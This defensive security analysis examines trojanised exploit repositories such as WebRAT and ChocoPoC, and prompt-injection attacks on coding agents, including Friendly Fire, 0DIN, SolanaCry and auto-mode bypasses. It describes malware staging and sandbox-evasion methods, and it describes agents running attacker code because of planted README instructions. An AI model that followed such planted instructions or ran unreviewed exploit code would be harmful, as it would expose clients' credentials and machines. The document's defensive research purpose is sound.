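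The download link led to a password-protected archive, with the password in the name of an empty file inside it. Password protection generally keeps malware scanners from reading an archive's contents, but an agent could find the password and unpack the files in a couple of commands. The archive contained a broken Windows library that served as a decoy, the malicious program, and a one-line script to start that program. It contained no exploit source code, which should have been enough reason for an agent to stop.

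Once started, the program gained administrator rights, switched off Windows Defender and downloaded WebRAT. WebRAT gives the attacker control of the machine, records keystrokes and the screen, and can watch through the webcam. It also steals from cryptocurrency wallets and from Steam, Discord and Telegram accounts. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) reports that WebRAT survives restarts by changing the Windows registry and creating scheduled tasks, and that GitHub has removed the repositories.

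Securelist thinks the likely targets are students and inexperienced professionals, because a competent researcher would open such files only on an isolated machine and would recognise WebRAT, which is well documented. Even if an agent's training data included that documentation, the agent might not recognise WebRAT, because the archive contains only the program that downloads it.

One of the CVEs, CVE-2025-59230, is a flaw in a Windows service that lets a user with an account on a machine gain higher privileges there. As with the Enlightenment exploit, the agent would have to run the code on the target, so WebRAT would infect the client's machine. The agent would confirm such a flaw by checking whether the program had gained higher privileges. This program did gain administrator rights, though not necessarily through that flaw, so the agent could report the vulnerability as confirmed even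 on a machine that the client had already patched.

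## ChocoPoC: malware in the packages an exploit installs

On 1 July 2026, the security companies YesWeHack and Sekoia reported a campaign that was harder to spot than the WebRAT one because its exploit scripts looked clean. The malware was in a transitive dependency, a package that another package required, and it stayed inactive unless somebody ran the exploit it came with. YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with Sekoia, calls the malware ChocoPoC and traces it to at least seven GitHub repositories, each with a prominent CVE in its name.

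| Published | CVE | Affected product | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | CVE-2025-64446 | FortiWeb, a firewall for websites | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| 8 December 2025 | CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) | React Server Components | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
| 31 December 2025 | CVE-2025-14847 (MongoBleed) | MongoDB, a database | slogsec, logcrypt.cryptography |
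| 29 May 2026 | CVE-2026-0257 | PAN-OS, the system on Palo Alto Networks firewalls | frint, skytext |
| 10 June 2026 | CVE-2026-10520 | Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices | frint, skytext |
| 16 June 2026 | CVE-2026-50751 | Check Point VPN | frint, skytext |
| 24 June 2026 | CVE-2026-48908 | SP Page Builder, an add-on for the website software Joomla | frint, skytext |

(The post dates the Check Point repository to June 2025, evidently a slip for 2026, given the CVE number.)

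The repositories came in two waves that used different packages and accounts, but the two companies are highly confident that one attacker ran both. The malware in each wave used the same unusual identifiers and the same check of its environment, which is good evidence of a single attacker.

The attacker worked quickly. MongoDB disclosed MongoBleed on 19 December 2025, and a researcher at Elastic Security published an exploit on 26 December, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The trojanised repository appeared five days later, so the attacker could have adapted working code instead of writing an original exploit.

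There may be more than seven repositories. Searching GitHub for the package names didn't turn up the others, so the researchers retrieved every requirements file for 2025 and 2026 from an archive that indexes exploit repositories by CVE, and found two more. They found others by tracing the accounts and email addresses behind the known ones. Both methods would have missed a repository that used an unknown package name and came from an unconnected account.

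### From the requirements file to the remote access trojan

The 2026 version worked in this order:

1. The repository's requirements file, a list of the Python packages that the exploit needs, included frint. Users normally install everything on such a list with a single command. It tells pip, Python's standard installer, to fetch the packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish.
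2. frint required a second package, skytext, so pip installed that as well.
3. skytext claimed to add colours to terminal text. It contained a compiled library, which a reviewer can't read as ordinary Python code. When the exploit script ran, Python loaded this library and the malicious code started.
4. The library decrypted several small scripts and wrote files into the folder where Python keeps its packages. One was a startup file, which Python processes every time it starts. The library also changed the files' dates so that they wouldn't stand out as new.
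5. The next time Python started, the startup file led it to launch a hidden second copy of Python, which ran a downloader. The downloader fetched another script from Mapbox, an online map service where the attacker had stored the script as map data.
6. That last script was ChocoPoC itself, a remote access trojan.

ChocoPoC collects saved passwords, cookies and browsing history from Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox. It also takes text files, notes, databases, network settings and command-line history. The attacker can send it commands, including any shell command or Python code. An agent's test machine may have no browser passwords, but an agent tends to leave clients' addresses and logins in notes and command histories.

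The downloader waits for Python to start again, which would make the infection harder to trace to the exploit. An operator who watched the network only while the exploit ran would probably have seen no contact with Mapbox. The wait would be short on an agent's machine, because agents run Python scripts constantly. If the agent installed every exploit's packages into one shared copy of Python, the trojan could start during a job for a different client.

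The traffic was also hard to recognise as malicious. The downloader looked up Mapbox's address through encrypted web requests, as the regreSSHion malware HESIOD apparently did for its own server, and then made what looked like a normal connection to Mapbox. A list of known malicious addresses wouldn't include a popular map service. However, an exploit for a firewall doesn't need to connect to Mapbox, so a rule allowing connections only to the target would have stopped the download.

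Running the agent on Linux would have protected it from the fake LDAPNightmare program, but not from skytext, which came in versions for both Linux and Windows.

### Installing the package was not enough to start the malware

YesWeHack writes in one place that the installation command triggers the infection, and in another that the library acts when the exploit runs. The technical account supports the second version. Installation put the malware on the disk, but according to that account's analysis, malicious activity started when the exploit ran and Python loaded the library. The analysis describes the earlier installation steps as a decoy.

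The format of skytext points the same way, because the package was available only as wheels. Python packages come either as source packages or as wheels, which are ready to install. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* explains that pip can't install a source package directly and must first build a wheel, using build software that the package specifies. Installing a wheel skips this stage. It just copies files into place and runs no arbitrary code, according to se-for-sci, a set of programming course notes.

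An agent that installed the packages, examined them and then decided against running the exploit would therefore have avoided ChocoPoC. The same approach would not reliably protect it from other exploits. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* shows that a source package anywhere in the dependency tree can run its own code during installation, or even when the user asks pip only to download it. The packages listed in an exploit's requirements file, and their dependencies, can easily include a source package.

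Malware in a package can also run from a startup file, which Python executes every time it starts. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes a malicious release of litellm, a Python package, published in March 2026. Its startup file stole cloud credentials whenever Python ran, even if no program loaded litellm. An agent that installed such a package and then inspected it with a Python script would start the malware by running the script. It is safer to download the package's files without pip, unpack them and read them, all on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

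### Why testing the package showed nothing

Analysts often examine a suspicious package by running it in a sandbox and recording what it does. Skytext did nothing suspicious when run alone. Before decrypting anything, its library checked whether Python had loaded the script of the exploit it came with, and stopped if the script was missing. The library also checked for debuggers, which analysts use to step through a running program.

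VirusTotal reported no detections for skytext either, so an agent can't treat a clean result as proof of safety. El Yadmani and colleagues had the opposite problem with the service, which gave them mostly false alarms.

An agent would have had to run the complete exploit with all its packages to trigger ChocoPoC in a test, then start Python again and keep recording to see the download. It could do both in an isolated environment, which would add a few minutes per exploit. But the next attacker can pick a different condition, such as a date or a reply that only a real target would send, and the tester has no way to know which conditions to reproduce. A clean test run is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is safe, which is a strong argument for limiting what the code can reach even after it has passed every test.

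Reading the exploit script would have done no better. LinuxSecurity's *Trojanized GitHub PoC Repositories Deliver ChocoPoC Malware to Security Researchers* advises checking the exploit's code for disguised commands, unexpected network connections and fixed internet addresses. Some of this advice would have helped with earlier fakes, but ChocoPoC kept all three signs out of the visible script. The script had to load the first package somehow, so the name frint was probably visible, but a line that loads a package for formatting text is easy to miss in a long exploit.

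The results might not have looked wrong either. *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026), a notice from the security centre UT Austin RSOC, states that the exploit in each repository ran as advertised. The original report describes the visible code only as almost entirely benign, which would also be true of a script that did nothing. If the exploits did work, a control test on a server known to be vulnerable would only have made an agent more confident in them.

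### What gave it away

On 25 June 2026, a GitHub user responded to a template that YesWeHack's vulnerability team had just published for Nuclei, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner. He suggested two exploits for a critical flaw in a Joomla add-on and asked for a matching template. The team at first suspected he was trying to trick them, but later concluded that he had probably passed on a public link without knowing about the malware.

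The team reviewed the code, its authors and every dependency before running anything. The second exploit's repository was a day old. Its owner had created the GitHub account two weeks earlier and set all its activity to private. The exploit needed frint, a package the researchers had never heard of, which had been on PyPI for about a month. frint needed skytext, which was also new and came only in compiled form. After VirusTotal found nothing, the team opened its library in Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs, and found heavily disguised code with encrypted blocks.

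YesWeHack, which sells a testing service with human reviewers, concludes that critical security decisions still need human judgement. A person made this discovery, but most of the clues were facts that an agent could look up in a few seconds each: the age of the account, the age of each package, what each package requires, and whether its source code is available. The agent would have to check the whole chain of dependencies, because frint on its own was merely obscure. The rule that would have stopped the regreSSHion archive, refusing compiled programs without matching source code, would also have stopped skytext if the agent applied it to packages that the repository's author hadn't listed.

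Rejecting new GitHub accounts and repositories would exclude a lot of genuine work, since the Nuclei community often refers to exploits from new or unknown repositories, and operators most urgently want exploits for the newest flaws. Rejecting new packages should exclude much less, because a genuine exploit mostly needs well-established packages, for instance to send web requests, and seldom needs one published last month.

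The age limit must be long, however. Downloads of frint rose on 5 May, so the package must have been at least seven weeks old when the researchers looked at it, although they described it as a month old. A 30-day limit would have let it through. Even 90 days might have been too short for slogsec, one of the packages in the first wave. Its downloads rose on 25 March 2026, four months after the first repository that used it appeared.

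An attacker could also defeat a check on account age by taking over a developer's ten-year-old account. The report links the accounts to email addresses that apparently belonged to other people, including students in Indonesia and Turkey, and credentials for two of the four addresses had appeared in leaks. UT Austin RSOC takes this to mean that the attacker used established developers' accounts, which made the repositories look more credible. But the evidence suggests, at least for the Joomla exploit, that the attacker opened a new account with a stolen email address, so checking the account's age would still have raised suspicion.

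A repository can also change after someone reviews it. The researchers estimate that the attacker created the Mapbox credentials for the first wave's downloader around 5 December 2025, more than two weeks after publishing the FortiWeb repository. The attacker may have been replacing an earlier account, or the repository may have been harmless at first. If it was harmless at first, an agent that approved it in November and downloaded it again in December would have run malware while relying on an outdated review. Pinning dependencies, which means fixing the exact version of every package, helps keep the installed code the same as the reviewed code.

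The main drawback of all this checking is that it takes time. YesWeHack builds tests for newly disclosed flaws and says every hour matters when attackers are about to exploit one widely. Its researchers admit that such urgency weakens good habits. An impatient operator may well turn off a check that delays the agent's first result. Looking up a dozen packages should take an agent a few minutes. Analysing an unfamiliar compiled library takes far longer, so it makes sense for the agent to reject the exploit instead and look for another.

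### What the 2,400 downloads measure

PyPI statistics show about 2,400 downloads of skytext, mostly on Linux. YesWeHack says these figures can't prove that systems were compromised, but considers them strong evidence that researchers and testers installed the package while using the exploits.

The number of infected machines could be much lower than the download count. Companies that copy or scan everything on PyPI add to the count, as do researchers investigating the malware. One person who rebuilds a test environment five times may count five times. The library acted only inside the expected exploit, so a machine that installed skytext but never ran the exploit wasn't infected. But the count covers only one package from the second wave, so it leaves out everyone who installed slogsec.

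Downloads of frint and skytext rose after flaws in FortiSandbox, Ivanti Sentry and the Joomla add-on were disclosed and exploits for them were published. Automated copying of PyPI would not follow vulnerability news so closely, so at least some of the downloads probably came from people or agents looking for exploits.

The report treats the rise on 5 May as a sign of a successful earlier wave of infections, which its data do not establish. On that day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Linux flaw Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities under attack, and exploits for it were spreading widely. A trojanised Copy Fail exploit would explain the rise, but none of the seven known repositories is for that flaw. The report also links the slogsec downloads on 25 March to a newly disclosed flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A simpler possibility is that some of the downloads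 came from users of the testing tool in which slogsec had turned up, or from people investigating the package, since a Chinese researcher published an analysis of it the next day.

### How the malware got into a testing tool

That tool was MDUT Extend, which a Chinese community develops for testing database security. It had included the trojanised MongoBleed exploit. The researcher, who uses the name Ch1ngg, described the malware on 26 March 2026, and YesWeHack and Sekoia later recognised it as an earlier version of ChocoPoC. Their report doesn't explain how the exploit got into the tool or how many users it infected.

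The attacker started a second wave within weeks. Its Mapbox account dates from around 19 April, and people were downloading the new packages by 5 May. By then, an agent's list of known malicious packages would have included slogsec, but the agent would still have installed frint.

YesWeHack calls the MDUT Extend case a double supply chain attack, because the attacker plants a malicious package in an exploit, which then carries it into a tool that many more people use. This had already happened months before SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026) presented it as a future danger. The Joomla exploit might have spread its malicious package the same way, since the person who recommended it wanted a test for Nuclei.

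MDUT Extend includes the MongoBleed exploit from GitHub, so an agent could have run it even under a policy that an operator might reasonably adopt, which allows established testing tools but forbids downloading exploits from GitHub. The agent would also have had fewer warning signs. GitHub shows who published the exploit and when, but in the tool it appears as just another feature, which users may trust because they trust the tool's developers.

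The risk to a tool's users depends partly on what its developers do with a community exploit. A Nuclei template is usually a text file that lists the requests to send and the responses that indicate a vulnerability. A developer who runs a trojanised exploit while writing the template may infect their own machine, but people who use the finished template don't install the exploit's packages. A tool that includes the original script and its requirements passes on those packages and any malware in them, as TermiAgent's containers would. A ChocoPoC repository would probably have built without errors, since its packages installed normally, and the malware would have stayed in the container until an agent ran the exploit.

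*Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware* (Paganini, 2026) describes programs on GitHub that posed as security tools, disabled the computer's defences and stole data. An agent that looks for a tool when it can't find an exploit runs much the same risk as it would with an exploit.

Operators can run the dependency check on tools as well as exploits. This is a fair amount of work for a large tool, but they need to do it only once per version, not for every vulnerability the agent tests. Removing a tool after a discovery like Ch1ngg's isn't enough to clean the machine. ChocoPoC's library wrote its startup file separately, so pip has no record of it and leaves it in place when the user uninstalls the package.

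## Repositories that led AI agents to run malware

Three repositories made public in 2026 led, or could have led, AI agents to run an attacker's program while doing other work. Researchers built two as demonstrations, and attackers built the third. None of the cases involved an agent confirming a CVE, but all three depended on an agent reading a stranger's documentation and running commands because of it, which agents that confirm CVEs do constantly.

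### Friendly Fire: a security check that ran the attacker's program

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack they call Friendly Fire. They took a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a malicious program that the library never used and documentation that made running the program seem like a normal part of checking the project. They then asked two coding agents to perform security testing on the folder, and both agents ran the program.

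The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, in four versions from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, and OpenAI's Codex, version 0.142.4. Claude Code ran on the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex ran on GPT-5.5. Both were standard Linux installations with no plugins or custom configuration files. The researchers turned on a setting, called auto mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex, that lets the agent work without asking a person to approve each step. Instead, an AI classifier checks the commands, and the agent stops only for those that look risky. The Hacker News (2026) noted that both settings were optional at the time.

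Milanov and Khlaaf published no success rate. They write that they repeated the attack numerous times "with success", which could mean it worked every time or just often.

The attack was designed for Sonnet 4.6 and worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, the newer models noticed that something was wrong. Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but they ran it anyway. What Opus 4.8 noticed should trigger the rule against running compiled programs without matching source code, but nobody had given it that rule. It might have obeyed the rule if it had been told, but an operator who wants the rule to hold should have a separate program enforce it.

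The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's source code contained any prompt injections, and both missed them. Agents sometimes catch cruder attacks. The maintainer of a Java testing tool had earlier added an instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents didn't.

AI Now describes the agents' task as merely reviewing source code, which makes the attack seem a little more impressive than it was. The agents were asked to do security testing, and a human tester given the same request might also run a project's own checks. An agent told only to read the files might have run nothing. Still, trusting a security check supplied by the people whose code was under suspicion was a serious mistake.

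An operator could easily ask an exploit-running agent to do much the same job as in Friendly Fire. For example, PentestGPT directs Claude Code or Codex, and its operator could add an instruction to check each exploit for malware before running it. The agent would have the same command line available during the check.

### What AI Now recommends

AI Now advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code, that can reach sensitive systems (including the machine it runs on), or whose output informs security decisions. An agent that confirms CVEs with public exploits does all of this by design, so an operator who followed the advice strictly could not use one. But AI Now wrote this advice for organisations with safety-critical operations. An operator who tests a copy of a small company's website can reasonably accept more risk.

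The Hacker News suggests watching for an agent that runs a program or script only because of instructions in a README or other document. This check is useful for an agent that reviews libraries, but it would be useless for one that runs public exploits, because nearly every exploit would trigger it.

AI Now doesn't think human approval solves the problem either, since people who approve commands all day stop paying attention. A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), supports this, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing these approvals. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one approval request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more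 requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Neither percentage measures how well a person or a classifier would do against Friendly Fire, where the command looked like a routine check. Exploit runs are even harder for a person to review before approving, because the command may show nothing about the script it starts, as in the BoardLight test.

### The companies' response and later tests

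Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. The two researchers mention no reply. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, neither company had answered a request for comment by publication.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, starting on 14 August. Its announcement doesn't mention Friendly Fire, but it includes a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode.

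The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4%, and it could be higher for other kinds. Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in this test, but a few weeks earlier it had run the Friendly Fire program in a slightly older version of Claude Code. Anthropic may have strengthened auto mode in between, or the scenarios may not have included anything like Friendly Fire.

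Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he can't see how any version of it could protect against a project whose instructions tell the agent to use a malicious helper package. ChocoPoC's victims installed a package of roughly this kind.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code. The agent downloaded an archive, and an ordinary command then ran a file from it as a side effect. Willison later acknowledged that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a malicious instruction. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

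Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80%, but Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each rate comes from only five runs. The attack clearly works, but three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Auto mode would probably help an exploit-running agent less than it helps a programmer. Among other things, it checks whether each action fits what the user wants, and a user who wants the agent to run a stranger's attack code has already approved the most dangerous action.

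### The 0DIN demonstration: malware that was never in the repository

Two weeks before Friendly Fire, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, showed that a repository containing no malware can still lead an agent to run it. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the set-up notes and installed the required packages, but the program stopped with an error. Claude Code then applied the project's recommended fix, which fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it.

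That command gave the attackers an interactive command line on the developer's machine, with all of the developer's permissions. They could have read any access keys stored in the environment, such as those for Anthropic's models, GitHub or Amazon's cloud, and installed something to keep their access. The developer saw only two routine status messages.

Hall and Engelbrecht don't report the model, the permission setting or a success rate. Their demonstration is good evidence that such an attack can work, but an operator can't use it to compare agents or settings.

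They also overstate how invisible the attack was, writing that the repository contained no malicious code and that every file in it would pass review. A reviewer could not have found the final command in the repository, but could have seen that one of the scripts ran whatever text it had just downloaded. A rule against exploits that run downloaded content would have stopped this attack, though it would also reject some genuine exploits that fetch a second tool.

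Relying on an earlier review of the repository is risky because the attacker can change the downloaded command at any time without changing the repository. Pinning the exploit's packages doesn't prevent this. An attacker could leave the command harmless until the repository had a good reputation.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a set-up command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. To do this reliably, an agent would have to save the fetched content and run the saved copy, because a second download might return something different.

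Agents that run exploits are especially vulnerable to this kind of trap because public exploits often fail, and an agent has to keep working after errors to confirm more than a few vulnerabilities. An exploit's publisher can write its error messages to direct what the agent does next.

An outbound network rule that allowed connections only to the target but left DNS lookups open would have been a partial defence. It would have let the command in, because the command arrived in the answer to a DNS lookup. It would have blocked the attackers' command line, which had to connect back to their server.

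### SolanaCry: a real repository aimed at coding agents

The security company AIR Security published its analysis of SolanaCry on 29 October 2026. *Никаких эксплойтов, только README* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a GitHub repository that posed as a starter kit for building applications on the Solana blockchain. When a developer asks an agent for a Solana application, the agent searches for a template and the fake kit comes up first. The repository had 286 stars, and its README included a command that downloaded a script and ran it directly in memory.

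The script installed NetSupport Manager, a commercial program that administrators use to control computers remotely. Thirteen of the 14 files were genuine, signed parts of NetSupport. The other held the attacker's settings, which turned off the visible notifications and the option to disconnect. The attacker could then control the screen, transfer files and run commands. The installer also made the program start with Windows and deleted some of its traces, including the command history.

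This would be an awkward case for a malware scanner, since nearly everything the script installed was legitimate software with a valid signature.

AIR Security presented no confirmed thefts, and Antipov gives no number of victims and describes no particular infected machine. The download address had stopped working by the time the researchers investigated, so they recovered the script from a web archive. They knew what it would have done but had not seen it run on a victim's computer. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware*, could suggest that attacks on agents succeeded, but the evidence for the repository's purpose is much stronger than the evidence that it worked.

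The attack would also have worked on a person who copied the command from the README, so even a confirmed infection wouldn't prove that an agent had caused it. AIR Security found a similar installer in fake material from 2025 about TradingView, a website for traders, and concluded that the attackers had adapted an old method for AI assistants. The command was for Windows, so an agent on Linux would probably have got an error. The agent might then have looked for another way to run the command, but it would still have ended up with Windows software.

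The researchers recommend checking repositories and requiring confirmation before agents run commands that download and start code. An agent that runs exploits would need an exception to the confirmation rule for the exploit itself, but rarely for anything it downloads from elsewhere while following the exploit's README.

SolanaCry also suggests how an attacker might reach an agent that searches for exploits. The repository ranked first in searches for what it claimed to offer, and it looked popular. An attacker could achieve both more easily with a new CVE, because few repositories appear in a search for its number and even a genuine exploit has few stars on its first day.

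### Reviewing code where nothing can run it

Friendly Fire showed that an agent with a command line can start malware while inspecting the code that contains it. Operators who worry about trojanised exploits therefore still face this risk if they have such an agent inspect the code first.

The operator can avoid this by splitting the work:

1. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, downloads the repository and its packages as files and installs nothing.
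2. A reviewing model reads the files. It has no command line and no network access, and holds no credentials.
3. The model returns a verdict in a fixed form, such as "accept" or "reject" with a reason chosen from a list.
4. Another ordinary program applies the operator's rules, for instance on compiled files, and decides whether the code may go to the test machine.

The fixed form matters because a prompt injection can still influence the reviewing model. A free-text report could carry text from the repository to the agent that runs the exploit. AI Now's warning about agents whose output goes unsanitised into an automated pipeline applies here. With a fixed form, the worst an injection can do through the reviewer is cause a wrong "accept".

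A reviewer could wrongly accept a malicious repository. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both missed the prompt injections in geopy when asked about them directly, and a reviewer who reads every file in a repository like 0DIN's will not find the final command. Separating review from execution keeps malware from running during the review, but the test machine still needs to be isolated when the exploit runs.

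The review should add little time, perhaps a minute or two per exploit, since a model can read a typical script quickly. The loss of coverage is harder to estimate. A reviewer without a command line can't unpack disguised code by running part of it, or open a compiled program in an analysis tool, so it will have to reject some exploits that a better-equipped reviewer would have cleared. If the vulnerability is important enough, the operator can send the rejected exploit to a person or to a second model on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing.

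The agent that runs the exploit also needs limits. If it can reread the README on the test machine and follow new instructions there, it can download something the reviewer never saw. It is safer to give it only the accepted files and the command to run them, and to send any fix that requires a new download back to the reviewer. This would slow debugging considerably, and some operators will find it too slow.

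### Whether a trojanised exploit has infected such an agent

None of the published analyses of the fake regreSSHion and LDAPNightmare exploits, WebRAT or ChocoPoC describes a trojanised exploit infecting an AI agent that was confirming a CVE. Nor do the accounts of Friendly Fire, the 0DIN demonstration and SolanaCry. The danger to agents that confirm CVEs is therefore still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

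The closest evidence from real networks involves agents that weren't testing exploits. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, published on 30 August 2026, reports that AI tools installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. Researchers found 120 domains with unclaimed references in their llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read. An attacker could exploit such references to give agents malware. Suspicious code isn't necessarily malware, but the agents evidently installed software because a document referred to it.

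An agent that runs exploits could easily have been infected without anyone reporting it. Download figures, such as those for ChocoPoC's packages, don't distinguish people from agents. Counts of infected machines, such as the 2,000 PCs in Paganini's report on fake security tools, don't either. A company that sells penetration tests also has little reason to announce that its agent exposed a client's passwords.

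The operator might not know that the agent ran malware either, especially if the trojanised exploit also worked. If the malware deletes the command history, as SolanaCry's installer did, the operator can reconstruct what happened only from logs kept on another machine.

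## What reviews of thousands of exploit repositories found

ChocoPoC and the earlier fakes show that trojanised exploits exist, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often an agent will come across one. Two groups have examined enough repositories for a rough estimate. El Yadmani and colleagues at Leiden University ran their tool SecurePoC on about 20,000 GitHub repositories to look for malware. VulnCheck's staff review thousands of public exploits a year, mainly to check whether the code is a real exploit.

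### How SecurePoC arrived at 2.5%

The Leiden researchers searched GitHub for CVE numbers three times between April 2022 and August 2024 and collected 92,602 repositories. Most were copies of one another. The researchers hashed each repository's latest version and kept one repository per hash, which left 20,423.

SecurePoC doesn't decide whether a repository is malicious. It searches the files for things that trojanised exploits often contain and shows them to an analyst:

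- compiled programs
- web addresses and IP addresses written into the code
- text encoded in base64 or hexadecimal, which are ordinary ways of storing data but also hide commands from a casual reader.

It then looks up the programs and addresses on VirusTotal, and also checks the IP addresses on AbuseIPDB, a database of addresses reported for abuse. Scanning the whole collection took about six hours on one server. The tool did not finish scanning 662 repositories because they were too large or took more than ten minutes. It flagged 5,874 of the other 19,761, or about 30%. The median flagged repository had 414 lines to read and only two flagged items, so the tool can save a reviewer a lot of time.

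An experienced analyst then checked a random sample of 367 flagged repositories. Of these, 312 contained compiled programs or web addresses, and VirusTotal reported something suspicious in 101 of the 312. The analyst confirmed malicious content in 33, about 10.5% of the 312. In the full collection, 4,839 repositories contained compiled programs or web addresses. If the same rate held for them, about 508 would be malicious, or 2.5% of all 20,423 repositories.

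Because the estimate is based on 33 confirmed cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 370 to 700 malicious repositories, or 1.8% to 3.4%.

The researchers reasonably call their figure a lower bound, since the analyst didn't count IP addresses or encoded text, and didn't inspect programs or web addresses that VirusTotal considered clean. They also checked 100 repositories that SecurePoC hadn't flagged and found none that were malicious, though three contained encoded material that the tool should have noticed. With a sample this small, the true rate among the nearly 14,000 unflagged repositories could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 400 more malicious repositories. These could easily include one like ChocoPoC's, with a clean script and malware in a transitive dependency.

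The rate may also be higher in the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, when operators most want an exploit. A collection made months later misses repositories that have since disappeared. By March 2025, 7,850 of the 92,602 repositories had gone offline, nearly all because their owners removed them.

### Why the 2022 figure was four times higher

In *How security professionals are being attacked* (2022), El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya reported that 4,893 of 47,313 repositories (10.3%) were malicious. They counted every repository that showed a suspicious sign, even if the only sign was a blacklisted IP address, so the lower figure in 2025 doesn't mean that GitHub had become safer.

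The paper found unexplained malicious Windows programs in 1,398 repositories, malicious base64 text in 78 and malicious hexadecimal text in 41. All 41 hexadecimal cases came from one of Curtis Brazzell's decoys. These three groups cover at most 1,517 repositories, so at least 3,376 of the 4,893 on the list, or 69%, were there only because of an IP address. The paper warned that such an address might come from a help text or a usage example.

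In June 2023 the group published a correction. After checking by hand how the exploits used the addresses and excluding known hacking tools, the researchers counted 899 malicious repositories out of 47,285, or 1.9%. In the 2025 study, the figure comparable to the original 10.3% is 9.6%, the share of repositories in which VirusTotal or AbuseIPDB flagged something. The two studies' unchecked figures are therefore close, as are their checked figures, although the 2022 collection included copies and the 2025 collection did not.

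An agent could reject every repository that these services flag. It would discard about a tenth of the repositories, most of them probably harmless, which is a small loss when a CVE has several exploits. But nobody knows how much malware would still get through, because the analyst confirmed only cases that VirusTotal had already flagged.

The 2022 paper also found that popularity doesn't help to identify safe repositories. At least three quarters of the repositories labelled malicious had no stars and no forks, and the same was true of the others. An agent that required stars would reject most exploits and could still pick a malicious one from the rest. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository that had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency.

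Exploits from well-known publishers can also be malicious. El Yadmani and colleagues found that a prominent European security company had shared an exploit containing a malicious program. The company later deleted the program, but an earlier fork of the repository still contained it. An agent should therefore prefer the current original to a fork, though here the original would also have infected anyone who ran it before the cleanup.

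### The MUT-1244 repositories

Unlike the surveys, Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) provides evidence of actual victims. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, traced 49 trojanised GitHub repositories to an attacker it calls MUT-1244. About half had CVE numbers in their names. Others posed as unrelated tools, such as a program for removing watermarks from PDF files.

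Datadog confirmed that victims had downloaded the repositories and run their code. The malware stole private SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, environment variables and command histories, all of which an agent's test machine may well hold. The attacker also used one of the fake tools, a supposed WordPress password checker, to obtain more than 390,000 credentials that the tool's users had probably stolen from other people.

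The attacker hid the malware in four ways:

1. Some repositories contained an exploit that probably worked, with a malicious command in the middle of a 45,000-line build file.
2. Some hid the malware in a binary file such as a PDF, and the fake exploit extracted it and ran it.
3. Some were copies of genuine exploit code with an encoded script added.
4. Some required a malicious package from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

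Datadog's researchers ran SecurePoC on their set of 49 repositories, and El Yadmani and colleagues report results for the first three methods. The tool flagged the binary file and decoded the hidden script so that an analyst could read it. It did less well on the build file, where it flagged several encoded strings that weren't malicious. The researchers still counted this as a success, because the output showed how long the file was and they thought this would make any analyst suspicious. That seems generous, since build files of this kind are often very long and an agent could reasonably conclude that the strings were harmless.

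The paper doesn't report any result for malicious npm packages or how many of the 49 repositories the tool flagged. The test also didn't include harmless exploits, so it can't show how often the tool raises false alarms. The test is good evidence that SecurePoC gives a human analyst useful leads, but weak evidence that an agent could rely on the tool alone.

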